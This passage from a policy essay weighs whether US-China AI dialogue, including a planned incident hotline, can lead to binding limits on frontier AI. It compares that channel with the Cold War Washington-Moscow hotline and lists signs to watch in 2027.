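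However, the 2023 rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public. A Chinese company could train a much more powerful model for internal use without breaking them, so they give American officials no proof that China would restrain its own frontier developers. A Chinese order limiting the largest training runs would be far more persuasive, and Beijing could issue one without waiting for the United States.

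The United States and China may have some common ground on testing. In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's November agenda also included testing before release. Both governments could, for example, require their companies to run the same tests of whether a system helps people make biological weapons. Each could then see whether the other had published the requirement, even if it could not watch the tests.

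### Does talking lead to limits?

Skeptics would say that since 2024 the United States and China have taken credit for cooperating on AI without giving anything up. They would point out that both countries kept racing after officials met in Geneva, and that the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons didn't require either country to change its plans. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Dialogue could even do harm if it satisfied voters who would otherwise have demanded limits.

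Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, nevertheless argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Several Chinese experts also see value in building institutions before a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Fudan University (2026) likewise described the May summit as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

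Talks can also be useful to a government that never intends to sign a treaty. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same things about America, so both governments have reason to attend but disclose little.

The usual precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the two countries signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link, which began working 71 days later, on August 30, 1963. The agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

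The AI channel reached the same age on December 5, 2026. By then neither government appears to have said that it was working.

The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union came before binding limits. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within weeks, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They limited missiles and missile defenses in 1972. But the hotline probably caused little of this, because negotiations on a test ban had begun in the 1950s and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments in 1962. The hotline helped them manage the arms race, but the Soviet nuclear stockpile still more than doubled between 1963 and 1972.

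That sequence also took nine years. If governments take as long to move from an AI hotline to limits on AI, frontier AI may be very different by then.

The two countries' record with other channels also supports the skeptics. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China halted talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has tended to treat contact as a favor it can withdraw, which is a serious problem for a channel meant for emergencies.

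In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche uses the Cold War contacts as an example but warns that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to call each other about an incident. He fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could slow progress.

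### What to look for in 2027

Skeptics and supporters of channels between the two countries should both expect 2027 to pass without a binding limit on frontier AI. Trump opposes one, and supporters think limits come later, so the lack of a treaty at the end of the year won't show which side is right.

If the skeptics are right, officials will keep meeting and issuing similar statements but will not publish a definition of a reportable incident. Decisions on chip exports will follow the trade negotiations, and the next serious dispute, perhaps over Taiwan or tariffs, will interrupt the AI talks. That dispute could come soon, because the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

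If the United States and China set up communication channels before agreeing to limits on AI, then early in the year they should name the offices that will run the incident line. They should also test the line and agree on what it is for. By the end of 2027, they should have a shared list of serious risks and perhaps a common test for advanced models. The AI talks should also continue through at least one dispute over another issue.

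The strongest evidence of a credible commitment would be one government warning the other about an incident that the other could not have discovered. A government that gives such a warning accepts embarrassment and reveals a secret for no immediate benefit. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have done anything comparable for the other on AI yet.
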